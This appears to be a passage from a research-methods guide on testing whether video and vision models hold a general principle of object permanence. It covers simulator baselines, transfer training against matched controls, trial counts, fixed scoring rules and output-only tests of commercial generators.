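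People's judgements also depend on the situation. *Rolling Motion Along an Incline* notes that people often misjudge sparse displays but can do well in complex environments that provide the right information. This pattern doesn't prove that people use a simulator, because sufficiently general rules might work equally well, as *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* points out.

Stored cases can also be enough for a narrow task. Smith and colleagues describe a model that matched human performance at judging which of two colliding objects was heavier. It averaged over only 50 earlier collisions, giving more weight to similar ones. They doubt that stored cases can explain judgements about stacks of blocks, because people can predict what will happen to arrangements they have never seen. A test of permanence therefore needs several settings, since stored cases might be enough to pass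 in just one.

### Using the simulator as a baseline

A researcher can use a noisy simulator to calculate how uneven the scores should be if the model has one correct principle and imperfect perception. The trials with visible objects show how large the perception errors are. The researcher then runs a physics engine many times on each test scene, each time adding random errors of that size to the true positions. The fraction of runs with the correct outcome gives an expected score for each setting.

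The researcher must estimate the size of the errors from the visible-object trials. If the researcher could adjust it separately for each setting until the simulator matched the permanence scores, the baseline would fit any result. The researcher can allow for memory similarly, by estimating from the screen trials how quickly errors grow while an object is hidden and applying that rate to the boxes.

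The test should then compare the observed scores with the expected ones rather than with their own average. If the simulator predicts 95% accuracy for moving boxes because the balls are large and well inside, the expected score is 38 correct answers in 40 trials, with a standard error of about 1.4. The second model gave only 20 correct answers, so noisy perception can't explain its failure.

The simulator also predicts which scenes within a setting should cause errors. A model with noisy perception should make the most errors when the ball is close to the edge of the box, and fewer when it is further in. A model that lacks the relevant regularity and guesses should fail as often on these easy scenes as on the hard ones.

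Luo and colleagues observed both patterns when they moved objects past a physical boundary in small steps, for example by sliding a box over the edge of a desk. Gemini 4 Argon, which answered in words, was right 38% of the time next to the boundary and did not exceed 90% until eleven steps away. Random error alone could not lower its accuracy below 50%, so it must also have misplaced the boundary. For the three video generators in this test, the probability of the event differed by at most 0.06 between the two sides. Noisy perception could explain so small a difference only if the errors were larger than the whole range of positions tested.

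A model may do worse than the baseline because it uses a general simulator that simplifies one kind of event badly, rather than because it learned piecemeal. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* cites evidence that simplified simulations can reproduce human errors.

### Training on one setting and testing the others

The most direct way to distinguish a shared principle from separate regularities is to improve the model in one setting and measure how its performance changes in the others. The researcher trains one copy of the model on clips of balls behind screens and an identical copy on a matched control curriculum.

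The screen clips must rule out narrower rules, such as that hidden objects stay where they were last seen or that whatever goes behind a screen soon comes out. They should therefore include balls that stop, balls that roll on and balls that have left before the screen lifts.

The control curriculum should use the same renderer, objects, screens and number of training steps, but the balls should pass in front of the screens. This copy then becomes just as familiar with the images without learning anything about hidden objects. The effect of the screen lessons in setting $j$ is

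$$T_j = S_j^{\text{screen lessons}} - S_j^{\text{control}},$$

where $S_j$ is the score after training. Without a control, the researcher could mistake familiarity with the images for physics, as the IntPhys gain from Xie and Alanwar's randomly jumping objects shows.

| Tested on | General principle | Separate regularities | Familiarity with the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| New scenes with screens | Better than control | Better than control | Same as control |
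| Still boxes | Better than control | Same as control | Same as control |
| Moving boxes | Better than control | Same as control | Same as control |
| Outside the frame | Better than control | Same as control | Same as control |

Both the training and the test should use cases where the model can still improve. The second model in the worked example already scores 100% with screens, so the researcher should train it on moving boxes and test whether it gets better at remembering objects outside the frame.

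Training the model on one setting at a time and testing it on the others would show where any boundaries lie between the regularities it has learned. If training on still boxes helps with moving boxes and vice versa, but neither helps with screens, the model may have learned one regularity for containers and another for screens. Xie and Alanwar's results suggest a boundary of this kind, because training on visible motion helped V-JEPA 2 retain uncovered balls but not balls in closed boxes.

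The researcher should repeat the perception check after training, because a model may learn a general principle from the screens and still fail to see what goes into a box. Brief training on a few clips is better, since heavy fine-tuning can erase useful knowledge, as Internò and colleagues found with orbits. Like the inductive bias probe, this test examines what the model tends to conclude from a little evidence. Transfer would show that the model applies what it learns about permanence across settings, but it may have learned the shared rule only during this training.

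### Decisions to make before the test

The number of trials needed depends on how small a difference the test must detect. Forty trials in each of eight settings give about an 80% chance of detecting uneven performance in a model that scores 84% in four settings and 66% in the other four. Upadhyay and colleagues used 25 simulated videos. With that many trials per setting, a right-or-wrong score near 50% would have a standard error of 10 percentage points.

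Measuring transfer takes more trials. If scores are around 75%, comparing two copies of a model on 40 separate trials each would reliably detect only differences of about 27 points or more. Detecting a 10-point difference would take about 290 trials per copy. Testing both copies on the same scenes usually reduces the number of trials needed, because some scenes are harder than others for both.

Related clips aren't independent trials. Xie and Alanwar used 360 IntPhys pairs from only 90 scenes, so they calculated their uncertainty by resampling whole scenes. They also trained their main Huge models three times, because two training runs with the same data can produce different models.

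Researchers should fix the scoring rule before they see results, because otherwise they could choose a rule that makes the same training look either helpful or harmful. Xie and Alanwar trained the Large V-JEPA 2 on natural video with several kinds of masks and some container clips. With a context of two frames, this training lowered IntPhys accuracy from 61.4% to 53.1%. When they instead took the lowest surprise over several context lengths, it raised accuracy from 45.0% to 63.1%.

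The test should also require a model to pass in each setting, rather than on average. Similarly, Li and colleagues required generators to pass their second and third tiers in every range of swing sizes.

The researcher should keep at least one setting, such as a coin in a closed hand or a toy in a drawer, out of all development. The researcher runs it once, after choosing the controls, the noise level and the scoring rule. Otherwise those choices may work only in the eight original settings.

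### Testing a model through its outputs alone

Most of the design works even if a researcher can only send clips to a commercial video generator and examine the results. The researcher can supply the beginning of both clips in each minimal pair, ask the generator to show the box being opened, and then count how often a ball appears. The prompt must not mention the ball. The two-ball timing test for gravity also needs only generated videos.

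Luo and colleagues tested generators in this way, though from single pictures. The best generator, Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, solved 18.3% of pairs on average, below the 25% expected from guessing. Scores were this low mainly because generators usually produced the same outcome for both pictures in a pair, so at least one outcome had to be wrong. Across all the generators, this happened in 89% of simulated pairs and 72% of real-world pairs.

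Luo and colleagues stated the right outcome in the prompt to test whether the generators could draw it. The best generator's score rose to 73.7%, so trouble with drawing explains only part of its failure. They also gave the real-world pictures to Gemini 4 Argon, which answered 87.3% of those pairs correctly in words, so the pictures contained enough information. Luo and colleagues conclude that the generators fail mainly at reading the state of the scene. But Gemini's success doesn't show whether the generators read the scene correctly. A generator that represented the box's position accurately but hadn't learned when a box falls would produce the same scores.

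Scoring generated videos also introduces errors. Luo and colleagues accepted an outcome only if two versions of Gemini agreed on it, and they counted unclear videos as wrong. In about 14% of simulated pairs, both versions labeled at least one video unclear. A permanence test should report such videos separately, since a ball that turns into a smear is a different failure from an empty box. The researcher should also generate several continuations of each clip, because a single one can't show whether the generator produces the ball nearly every time or only about half the time.

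Unusual containers make copying less likely, but the researcher can't rule it out without access to the training data. The researcher also can't run the transfer experiment without being able to train the model. If the generator accepts long clips, a partial substitute is to start the input with several demonstrations of balls behind screens and end it with a closed box. Better results on the box than after demonstrations with visible balls would be evidence of transfer. A lack of improvement would be little evidence against transfer, because the generator may not use the demonstrations.
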